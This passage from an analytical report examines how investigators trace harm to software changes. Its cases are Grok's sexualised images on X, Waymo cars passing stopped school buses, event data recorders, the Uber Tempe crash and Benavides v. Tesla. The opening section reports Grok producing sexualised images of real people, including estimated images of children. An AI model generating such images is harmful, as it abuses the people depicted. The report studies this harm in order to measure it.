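|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | People in minimal attire | Under 10% |
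| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Explicit requests for intimate images of real people that Grok fulfilled | 3% |

Scaled up to all of Grok's images in the period, the Times estimate is 1.8 million sexualised images. CCDH's is about 3 million out of 4.6 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Sampling error is tiny for a share of 65 percent in a sample of 20,000 images, so most of the gap between the two estimates must come from what each group counted. As a rough check, Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour on one day in early January, or 160,000 a day. The Times estimate averages 200,000 a day.

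CCDH also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. It extrapolated that figure from 101 such images in its sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

The counts from December and January do not establish that the people shown had objected, because a picture like Musk's own would also count as a person in minimal attire.

### How the counts moved

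Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell considerably after X restricted the feature to paying users. Verified users made 22 percent of the images before the restriction, according to AI Forensics, and nearly all of them afterwards. If verified users had kept making images at the same rate, the paywall alone would have cut the total by 78 percent.

The share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from about half to under 10 percent by 13–14 January, slightly before or just as X announced its new block. AI Forensics took this to suggest that X had put some safeguards in place. But the remaining, paying users might have asked for different things, or the craze might have been ending. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart without knowing when X switched on its filters.

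After the announcement, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The later data are consistent with a filter aimed narrowly at bikinis. Bouchaud had found "bikini" prominent in users' requests in late December. In February and March, 5 percent of the intimate images that Fontana and colleagues confirmed involved a change into swimwear, while 54 percent involved or overlapped with another kind of change into a sexualised outfit.

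The fall from 65 to 3 percent in the table exaggerates the improvement, because the last study used a much narrower definition. Fontana and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the abuse rose or fell, because they have no comparable data from before the restrictions. X refused their request for data in late 2025.

### Was it the feature or the publicity?

The daily number of images rose fourteenfold after Musk's posts, and the feature's launch two days earlier can't easily explain all of that increase. Even if Grok had made all 311,762 of the earlier images on 29 and 30 December, when the feature was already available, that would be about 156,000 a day, less than a third of the average of 489,000 a day afterwards. AI Forensics also says requests to undress people had been increasing throughout December, before the launch. New features take time to catch on, so Musk may not be responsible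 for the whole increase, but publicity probably explains much of it.

News coverage prompted Tesla owners to report phantom braking that would have happened anyway. On X, publicity led people to ask Grok for images they would not otherwise have requested. This increased the harm itself, but only because Grok produced the images.

The restrictions support this explanation. The story kept growing between 9 and 14 January, as the UK regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general opened investigations and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. If attention had been enough to keep the images coming, their share should not have collapsed that week. However, hostile coverage may have attracted fewer imitators than Musk's joke did. Most likely, the feature made the abuse easy and publicity multiplied it, in which case most of the images would not have existed without both.

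Grok's website and app could have served as a comparison group, because X's restrictions did not cover them. If sexualised images had fallen on X but not on the site and app, fading interest would be a poor explanation. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, but most use of the site and app is private, so outsiders had no rate to compare with the rate on X. Some users may also have moved from X to the site or app, in which case the fall on X overstates the fall in abuse.

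Researchers could also have compared countries. X said it would block such images in places where they were illegal, but it was not immediately clear where, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. With a list of countries and dates, researchers could have run a difference-in-differences analysis. They would have had to group images by the requester's location, because a woman in a country with the block could still appear in an image made elsewhere.

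The withdrawal did more to stop new images than to remove existing ones. Bouchaud found in early January that most of the content was still on X, so a drop in new images did not help people whose pictures were already there.

Regulators can obtain much of the missing information. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents and data on Grok until the end of 2026, and opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act. When Vergnolle (2026) wrote *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* on 3 December, she still treated that investigation as a test of whether the EU can enforce its rules. In October, Ofcom (2026) published an update on its own investigation. The Commission may never need to work out how much of the increase was due to Musk and how much to the feature, because the question under the Act is whether X properly assessed and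 reduced the risks of its service.

### Rollouts that teach little

A change on a company's servers can reach every user within hours, leaving no unaffected users for comparison. If the harm follows quickly, as it does when a system generates an unwanted image, investigators can still use an interrupted time series, which tracks the rate of harm before and after the change. If a chatbot gradually made people more dependent on it over several months, there would be no jump on any particular day for this method to detect.

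Investigators can't use dates alone to separate the effects of changes that arrive together or within days of each other. This applies to Replika's age checks and its removal of erotic role-play, and to X's paywall and its filters, as it did to Claude Code.

When users choose when to install an update, investigators can sometimes group them by when the company offered it, whether or not they installed it. Drivers don't control when an update first becomes available, so the groups offered it earlier and later both include people who are eager to install it and people who are reluctant. Grouping them this way makes an effect harder to detect, because some cars in the group offered the update don't have it. If the update adds four collisions per million miles and cars with it account for only half of that group's miles, the group's rate will rise by two collisions per million miles.

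## How was a robotaxi fault traced to one software release?

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to pick up or drop off children. Texas law requires other drivers to stop and wait when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign. No car hit a child, but driving this dangerous still counts as field harm. Waymo later blamed many of the incidents on one software release with a known date.

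### What the bus cameras recorded

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and away down the other side. NHTSA learned of the incident from the news and opened an investigation, PE25013, on 17 October. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one media report and no complaints. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably occurred.

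The Atlanta case prompted the Austin school district in Texas to review footage from its own buses, and it soon found Waymo cars passing them illegally, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's bus drivers had reported nothing, but School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* says all 519 of its buses had cameras. Staff at a contractor, BusPatrol, filter the recordings, and the district's police decide which ones show a violation. The district then mails a citation to the car's registered owner, which for these cars is Waymo.

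Austin ISD told Waymo in a letter on 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district about software updates. In one, a car drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop running its cars during the morning and afternoon school runs. Waymo disagreed with the district's view of the risk and refused.

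The cameras were already running and the district was already ticketing Waymo before anyone in Austin was looking for a pattern. Publicity therefore can't have inflated this count the way it inflated complaints about Tesla's phantom braking.

### Waymo's explanation

Waymo filed a recall on 10 December. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company traced the behaviour to a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the car predicts what other road users are about to do. The car's software also had an older feature meant to keep it from holding up priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. The fault arose from the two together:

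1. The car slowed or stopped for a school bus, as it should.
2. Using the new predictions, the software wrongly calculated that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The older feature responded by moving the car on, while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the August release. On Waymo's account, then, the release passes the "but for" test, although the fault also depended on the older feature. Waymo repaired the older feature so that the new software no longer puts getting out of the way ahead of waiting for a school bus. It doesn't mention reversing the change to the predictions.

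The dates fit this explanation fairly well. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. The first event that it later attributed to the fault happened on 22 September, the same day as the Atlanta incident, though Waymo doesn't say where. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, dating from 25 September to 14 November. In October its engineers were studying a rise in the rate at which its cars passed stopped buses. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release, and it reached the cars between 5 and 17 November.

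The software was released on 20 August, the day after Austin's school year began. Violations would have jumped that week whatever the software did, because the school buses had just come back, so an outsider who knew only the release date could easily have blamed the software by mistake. The mid-September deployment date is much more useful, because most cars were still running the older software for about the first four weeks of term. If Waymo is right, violations should have been rarer in those weeks than afterwards.

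FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* gives only the overall period for the 19 violations, 19 August to 14 November, so it doesn't allow that check. But NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the district's cameras had been catching Waymo cars since the first week of school, which hints that the problem was older than the release.

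Waymo's explanation also does not account for all the Austin cases. Even if all 12 linked citations came from Austin, seven of the district's 19 violations must have had another cause. If some of the 12 came from Atlanta, where schools recorded six violations, the number is higher. The videos also suggest more than one fault. In Waymo's account, the car first slows or stops for the bus, but Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that some cars had not stopped at all.

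Waymo had far better evidence than anyone else and was admitting a defect, but it also had an incentive to blame a release it had already replaced. It wrote that the behaviour "only manifested with" the August release. It gave no rates for the earlier software and didn't say whether its engineers had replayed the incidents on the previous release to see if the car would have waited. The attribution is probably right for the 12 citations, because the mechanism is specific and the timing fits, but it doesn't explain why Waymo's cars passed school buses in general.

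### Why the cameras couldn't show the cause

A bus camera can show a car stopping and then setting off too early, but several faults would look the same on video. The software might have failed to detect the stop arm, or mistaken the bus for some other large vehicle. Hafezizadeh thought the cars treated the bus like a stop sign, where a driver stops briefly and then goes. That is a sensible reading of the videos, and he could not have learned from them about a feature meant to avoid holding up buses.

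To tell these faults apart, an investigator has to see what the software was calculating at the time. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, the agency asked for a reconstruction of each incident showing the car's planned path next to the paths it had predicted for other road users. It also asked for:

- the exact software version on the car at the time
- video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until 30 seconds after it
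- the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus
- every relevant change since March 2020, with its date, the reason for it and the versions before and after
- any part that remote staff had played

The predicted paths would have been the most revealing item, because the August release had changed how the software produced them. With the count of encounters, NHTSA could have measured exposure properly.

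Before that, the regulator knew little more than the school district did. On 24 November, a week after the fix had reached every affected car, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had developed or installed a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced a recall in early December, just after NHTSA had sent its longer list of questions.

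### Had the cars received the fix?

The five violations after 5 November all happened by 14 November, while Waymo was still sending out the fix, so any of those cars could have been running the old software. The Austin district took the violations as proof that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". The complaint about speed was fair, but the violations didn't show that the updates weren't working as intended.

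At least one car probably still had the fault on 14 November. Waymo linked a citation from that day to the old fault, which makes sense only if the car had not yet received the fix or the fix had failed on it. Waymo could show when each car received the fix by publishing the installation times. If Waymo's letter gave the district the impression that every car already had the update, the letter was premature by up to 12 days.

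Five violations occurred in about a week and a half, when the average since August would predict about two. At that rate, five or more would occur by chance about once in 25 times. But the average includes the weeks before the August release was in wide use. If the release made violations more frequent, as Waymo says, the rate just before the fix would have been above the average anyway.

Violations after 17 November are a better test, because by then every affected car had the new software. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* describes one from 1 December, when a car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* lists others on 11, 12 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24. Federal crash investigators mention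 one more, on 14 January. The resulting total of 25 matches the number of tickets the district had issued Waymo since August, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported on 9 March.

So the fix did not stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses. It may still have made them do it less often.

### What six violations can settle

The fairest simple comparison excludes the rollout, when only some cars had the fix. The cameras recorded 14 violations from 19 August to 5 November, about 11.4 school weeks, and six from 18 November to 16 January.

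Those two months contain nearly nine calendar weeks, but children don't ride school buses in the holidays. Assuming that schools closed for the week of Thanksgiving and for two weeks around Christmas, only about six of the weeks count:

Before: 14 / 11.4 = 1.23 violations per school week

After: 6 / 6 = 1.00 violations per school week

The weekly rate fell by 19 percent. Dividing the six violations by nine calendar weeks would give 0.67 a week and an apparent fall of 46 percent, most of it due to the holidays.

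The next table compares the violations in each period after the fix with the 14 before it. The formula used earlier for Tesla's crash rates gives the uncertainty in the comparison.

| Period after the fix | Violations | Weeks | Ratio of rates | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 16 January, calendar weeks | 6 | 9 | 0.54 | 0.21 to 1.41 |
| To 16 January, school weeks | 6 | 6 | 0.81 | 0.31 to 2.12 |
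| To 6 March, school weeks | 6 | 13 | 0.38 | 0.14 to 0.98 |

The data through mid-January are compatible with anything from a fall of more than two thirds in violations per school week to a doubling. If the 25th ticket was for 14 January, extending the count to early March adds about seven school weeks and no further violations, and the fall then looks real, though only barely.

The end date matters this much partly because journalists and officials tend to update the count after another violation. A period that ends just after two violations in three days will make the rate look too high. The March total could be too low, because the district has to review the footage before it sends a ticket, and any violation in the last week or two might not have been counted yet.

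The fall in violations also came late. All six violations happened in the first six school weeks after the fix, and none happened in the next seven. If six violations were scattered at random over 13 weeks, they would all land in the first six only about once in 100 times. That figure overstates the case a little, because seeing the gap is what prompted the calculation. But a fix completed on 17 November should have reduced violations from 18 November, so something that changed in January may explain more of the fall. Waymo was still working on the problem over the winter. In early December it spent four hours testing two of its cars with seven of the district's buses, and School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reports that Waymo was also working with the district to test stop-arm lighting patterns.

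The cameras recorded six violations in the six weeks to mid-January. If the fix did nothing, about seven would be expected at the old rate. If it eliminated the August fault but left the causes of the seven unlinked violations in place, about three would be expected, since those seven occurred over 13 school weeks. Six is too close to both predictions to rule out either.

If the fix had halved the violation rate, investigators would have needed about 24 violations before it and 12 after for the interval to exclude 1. At Austin's rate, that would have taken roughly 20 school weeks on each side of the fix. The August release was in wide use for about two months, and nobody would want to leave a fault like this running longer to improve the statistics.

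School weeks are also only a rough measure of exposure, meaning how often a Waymo car met a stopped bus. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that its cars safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters a week, but that figure covers the whole United States, and the Austin fleet may have grown over the winter.

The district's records could have provided a substitute. It had mailed more than 6,700 citations to all drivers since August by the time it had counted 19 Waymo violations. Human drivers did not receive Waymo's software, so their citations can serve as a comparison group. School holidays, bad weather and broken cameras would reduce both counts by about the same proportion. An investigator could divide Waymo's citations by everyone else's for each week and see whether the ratio fell in November or in January. The ratio wouldn't correct for growth in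 Waymo's fleet, and six violations would still be very few.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

Counting the six violations together assumes they are the same kind of failure, but at least one had a cause that the recall report doesn't mention.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but does not regulate carmakers, opened its own inquiry in January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the 12 January incident. An empty Waymo car, travelling in the opposite direction to a bus that was picking up students, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who can advise Waymo's cars from a distance. After another vehicle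 passed, the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. A vehicle behind it followed, bringing the total to six, five of them ordinary cars.

In the fault that Waymo described, the software determined without human input that the car was in the way. In this case, it waited and requested human input, and a person gave the wrong answer. So the November fix could have worked as intended and the car would still have passed the bus.

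The NTSB has established that the remote assistant gave a wrong answer, but it has not yet decided on the probable cause, so School Bus Fleet's headline that the NTSB determined human error was responsible goes too far. The NTSB may want to know what the assistant could see on the screen, why the software needed help with a bus whose red lights were flashing, and why one mistaken reply was enough to send the car forward. If the November release made cars wait longer at buses and request help more often, it would also have given remote staff more chances to make this mistake. In December, NHTSA asked Waymo how it designs changes to the remote assistance interface, and a dated list of those changes would help test this idea.

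### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed PE25013 and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 cars. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

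NHTSA's statement gives the share of incidents that came after the fix, not the rate, so it doesn't show whether the fix worked. Waymo's August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and nearly a year passed between that date and the new query. If NHTSA had counted 40 incidents in those nine weeks and 60 in the roughly 36 school weeks that followed, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.7, or by more than 60 percent. Outsiders can't calculate the real rates because, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA marked the total and the number reported by Waymo as confidential.

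The agency must be counting more than Austin's tickets, because most of those came before the fix was complete. The district counted 19 violations before then and six more by early March. NHTSA had asked Waymo for every incident it knew of, including those that only Waymo's own monitoring had detected. The agency's broad definition covered any pass while the stop arm was out or beginning to extend. If many of the later incidents came from Waymo's monitoring, part of the increase might be because Waymo had started looking harder for them.

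This could also explain how both statements can be true. A car can pass a stopped bus without receiving a citation, as one did in the first event that Waymo traced to the August fault. Citations depend on a camera or a police officer, and not every city has cameras on its buses. The cars also had few school buses to pass during the summer.

Even so, Waymo's statement would be good evidence of improvement in Austin if the district kept its cameras running and kept sending tickets. The period from the end of March to early November included roughly 20 school weeks, leaving out the summer. At the previous winter's rate of about one violation a week until mid-January, Waymo would have received around 20 citations. Receiving none would be a real change, but it wouldn't show that the November 2025 fix was responsible, because Waymo could have changed its software and remote assistance several times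 since then.

The outcome of NHTSA's query will depend partly on what the fix was supposed to do. In its recall report, Waymo described the defect as cars stopping for a school bus and then setting off too soon, as the car did on 12 January. If most of the later incidents involved remote assistants, or faults older than the August release, the software may have fixed the fault Waymo found, but the recall may still have been inadequate.

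## What can a recorder prove about a single crash?

A single fatal crash gives investigators no rate to compare, so they must rely on what the car recorded. Nearly every new car sold in the United States has an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of driving data around a crash. NHTSA's rules, known as Part 563, don't require carmakers to install a recorder, but they specify what it must save if a car has one. The agency estimates that 99.5 percent of light vehicles from the 2021 model year have a recorder that complies.

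Carmakers must also ensure that a tool for downloading the data is commercially available, so a police officer or an injured person's expert can read the recorder without the manufacturer's help. They can rarely do that with the more detailed logs that driving software produces.

### Eleven readings

Most cars now on the road follow the original version of Part 563. Their recorders must save three signals for the five seconds before a crash: the car's speed, how far the accelerator was pressed (or the throttle was open), and whether the brake was on. Each signal is recorded twice a second, which gives 11 readings counting the one at the start. The same timing applies to engine speed, steering, anti-lock braking and stability control if the recorder stores them. Recorders must also save data about the crash itself, such as how abruptly the car's speed changed and when the airbags inflated.

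At 62 mph a car travels 45 feet between readings, and a driver can press and release the brake in that gap. The signals also aren't synchronised. A reading labelled one second before the crash may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the impact, so investigators can't always tell whether a driver braked before or after steering.

Five seconds is often too short as well. Researchers at Virginia Tech, working for NHTSA, found that recorders missed the start of the driver's steering in 64 percent of intersection crashes, 80 percent of rear-end crashes and 88 percent of crashes where a car left the road. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule published that December, extended the recording to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, or 201 readings per signal.

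SAE International, an engineering body, objected that the extra seconds would almost always show a car driving steadily. General Motors thought eight seconds was enough. The case for 20 seconds depends heavily on intersections, where a driver's approach and crossing can take more than 18 seconds. Without intersections, the Virginia Tech figures would have supported about 12 seconds.

The longer recording was supposed to start with cars built from September 2027. Manufacturers asked for more time, saying they needed larger memory chips and more backup power, and NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) granted it. For each large manufacturer, a quarter of new recorder-equipped cars must now comply from 1 September 2028. The share rises by a quarter each year and reaches 100% on 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032. In 2024 the agency had found no compelling reason for a phase-in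 and had estimated that a bigger backup capacitor would cost two cents per car.

### What the recorder leaves out

Even 201 readings would tell an investigator very little about the software. Part 563 doesn't require a record of whether driver assistance was on, what the sensors detected, what the software decided or which version was running. Some manufacturers record the driver-assistance status voluntarily. The NTSB told NHTSA that investigators need more than the current signals to understand crashes involving these systems. NHTSA replied that new signals were outside the scope of a rule about recording time, though it might add them later. (UN and Chinese rules provide for a separate recorder for automated driving.)

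The amendment could even reduce what investigators learn about software. When NHTSA proposed it, the main US carmakers' association warned that some companies might stop recording driver-assistance status to free up memory. NHTSA gave manufacturers more time to comply than first proposed, but accepted that they might reuse memory that now holds data they record voluntarily.

The basic signals can still settle some disputes. In June 2026 a Tesla left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver blamed the car's self-driving software. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, investigators found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode the system. Accelerator position, one of the signals Part 563 covers, can contradict a driver's claim that the car sped up by itself, but it can't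 show why the driver pressed the pedal.

A recorder may also save nothing. It stores data permanently only if an airbag or similar device fires, or if the car's speed changes by about 5 mph within 0.15 seconds. A two-tonne car that hits a pedestrian at 39 mph loses less than 2 mph, which is too small a change to trigger storage.

### Tempe, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She died of her injuries. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Uber's logs recorded how the software had classified Herzberg and where it expected her to go, and the NTSB used them in its 2019 report to reconstruct the last few seconds:

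| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
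| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the car hit her, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her movement, so it kept treating her as an object that had just appeared, even though she was walking steadily across the road.

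The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency manoeuvre, to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds remained. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently, because Uber had set it to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether.

Speed and brake readings alone would have shown a car travelling at about 44 mph that hardly slowed. Sensors that missed Herzberg completely could have produced the same readings, but that would have been a different fault with a different remedy. Investigators could identify the faults precisely from the log, but it did not establish who or what was to blame. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's poor safety procedures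 among the contributing factors.

### The missing snapshot in Benavides v. Tesla

Uber gave the NTSB its logs, but in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the injured man and the dead woman's family spent years trying to get comparable data.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a 2019 Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Travelling at about 62 mph in a 45 mph zone, the car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked beyond the end of the road. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. She died and he was severely injured.

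*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Washington Post reporters Thadani and Siddiqui, traces what happened to the car's "collision snapshot", a package of data showing what its cameras had detected. The car sent the snapshot to Tesla's servers immediately after the crash. After the servers confirmed that it had arrived, the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do. The contents of a file marked this way usually stay in place until the computer needs the space.

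The police had removed the Autopilot computer from the wreck. In June 2019 the investigator, Corporal David Riso, took it to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026) reports that the technician had no training in recovering such data and had never done it. The technician later swore he had not powered up the computer. Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that the computer had been transmitting data during the inspection.

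Investigators keep a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence and what they did to it. Switching on a car's computer is enough to alter the evidence. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said that powering up the unit starts automatic processes, which can include a software update. An update could overwrite the snapshot. It could also replace the software version that was running at the time of the crash, which investigators need if they suspect that a change was responsible.

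The usual alternative is to copy the memory without starting the computer and work only on the copy. The plaintiffs did this in October 2024, after retrieving the computer from the Florida Highway Patrol. A hacker known as greentheonly extracted the contents with Tesla's representatives present, while a forensic specialist checked each step. The specialist made four copies, one for each party. Within minutes, the hacker found the snapshot and confirmation that Tesla's servers had received it.

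The plaintiffs were lucky that the computer still existed. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Mike Nelson, a lawyer not involved in the case, describes insurers selling wrecked cars whose parts ended up all over North America. He advises owners to ask their insurer to put the car on hold. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, says in the same article that plaintiffs commonly get a large spreadsheet of the data a Tesla has sent to the company, including whether Autopilot was on. A memory card behind the dashboard holds more data, but in a proprietary format that is hard to read.

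### What the snapshot showed

The recovered data showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. It also showed the software planning a path straight through the Tahoe. According to Kushner, the software had also identified the stop sign and the end of the road but gave no forward collision warning. The car's only late alert came 1.65 seconds before impact.

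Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that the snapshot helped the company, because it proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching. The plaintiffs argued that it proved the car had failed to warn him. The distances help to separate these claims. At 62 mph a car covers 91 feet a second:

170 / 91 = 1.9 seconds from detecting the Tahoe to the impact

116 / 91 = 1.3 seconds from detecting the pedestrian to the impact

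Drivers commonly take about 1.5 seconds to react to a hazard. A driver who looked up only when the software detected the Tahoe would have travelled about 136 feet before braking, leaving 34 feet to stop in. So Smith's point holds only for a driver who was already watching the road and had seen the stop sign and the junction from further away.

The car itself could have reacted faster. Hard braking on a dry road, at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, stops a car from 62 mph in about 160 feet. Immediate full braking at 170 feet might have stopped the car just short of the Tahoe, or slowed it enough for a low-speed collision. But Tesla said McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control and disabled automatic emergency braking. The company's representative also testified that in 2019 the emergency braking was not designed to work in a T-junction collision.

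An event data recorder could have supported the point about the accelerator. It could not have shown that the car had detected anything.

### Why Tesla did not produce it

Tesla denied hiding the snapshot. Smith called the company "clumsy," blamed a "perfect storm" of mistakes, and told the jury that Tesla had believed it didn't have the data and then found that it did. That account is hard to reconcile with the testimony of David Shoemaker, Tesla's Autopilot manager, who thought somebody at the company had probably deleted the copy on its servers, most likely while deleting a large batch of files.

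Shoemaker also testified that Tesla receives either the whole package or nothing. Tesla had given Riso one video from the car, which, if Shoemaker was right, was evidence that the whole package had arrived. But in a letter that Kushner dates to November 2024, Tesla's outside lawyers still maintained that the transmission had not included the snapshot.

The plaintiffs' lawyers believe that Tesla acted deliberately. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence of that, but she ordered Tesla to repay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving the data.

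### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 the jury found that the car had a defect that was a legal cause of the harm. It assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33 percent to Tesla. News reports put the award at either $243 million or $329 million. The higher figure, used by Bolado (2025), in *Tesla Tries To Undo $329M Autopilot Crash Verdict*, includes McGee's share:

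| | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Compensation for all the harm | 129 |
| Tesla's 33 percent of that | 42.6 |
| of which to the Benavides family | 19.5 |
| of which to Angulo | 23.1 |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | 200 |
| Total owed by Tesla | 242.6 |

The jury divided responsibility for the crash between McGee and Tesla. Tesla's 33 percent share is not the probability that its design caused the crash, since both parties' conduct can have been necessary for it. If McGee had kept his eyes on the road, or if Autopilot had refused to operate there, Benavides might have lived.

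In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial. Failing that, they asked it to limit the punitive damages to three times the net compensation, Electrek reports. That cap would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in August.

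### No update was on trial

*Benavides* is a poor precedent for blaming a software update, because the plaintiffs objected to how Tesla had designed Autopilot and what it had told drivers, not to a change. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The brief argues that such features were not standard in 2019, and that Florida law judges a product by the technology available when the company made it.

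The plaintiffs therefore compared the car with a better design that Tesla could have sold, rather than with the previous release. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that Autopilot switched itself off when a driver ignored its warnings, but became available again as soon as the driver shifted into park and back into drive. This had happened to McGee 23 times in three months, including once on the fatal drive. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this theory speculative, and the judge left it to the jury.

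If the plaintiffs had blamed an update instead, the snapshot would not have proved their claim. It shows that the system detected the Tahoe and did not stop for it, but the previous version might have done the same.

### Running the crash again

Investigators can test whether a software change caused the crash by replaying the recorded inputs on the previous version. They should first replay them on the version that was running during the crash. If that version doesn't reproduce the decisions in the log, the replay is missing something, such as a camera's calibration, the map or the original computer's timing, and a replay on the older version would prove nothing. Once it does, investigators can run the older version on the same recording.

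If both the old and new versions fail, the fault predates the update. If only the new one fails, the update is a likely cause. A release often contains many changes, so engineers can then restore the old components one at a time to find which change causes the failure. Some driving software is partly random (language models are usually more so), so engineers may need to repeat each run and count how often it fails.

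The recording also has to start early enough. Software like Uber's uses a person's past movement to predict where they will go, and Tesla's computer was designed to keep five seconds of video from before the airbags fired. If a replay starts at the beginning of such a clip, the software lacks the history it would have had on the road, so a poor result in the first second or two may be an artefact of the replay.

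### When the recording stops being true

Replaying a crash recording through the earlier version can show what that version would have decided first, but not reliably what would have happened next. Suppose a car running an updated version hits a cyclist at 30 mph without braking. In the replay, the old version brakes 1.5 seconds before the recorded impact, when the car is 66 feet away. Firm braking stops a car from 30 mph in about 43 feet, so the car would apparently have stopped about 23 feet short of the point of impact.

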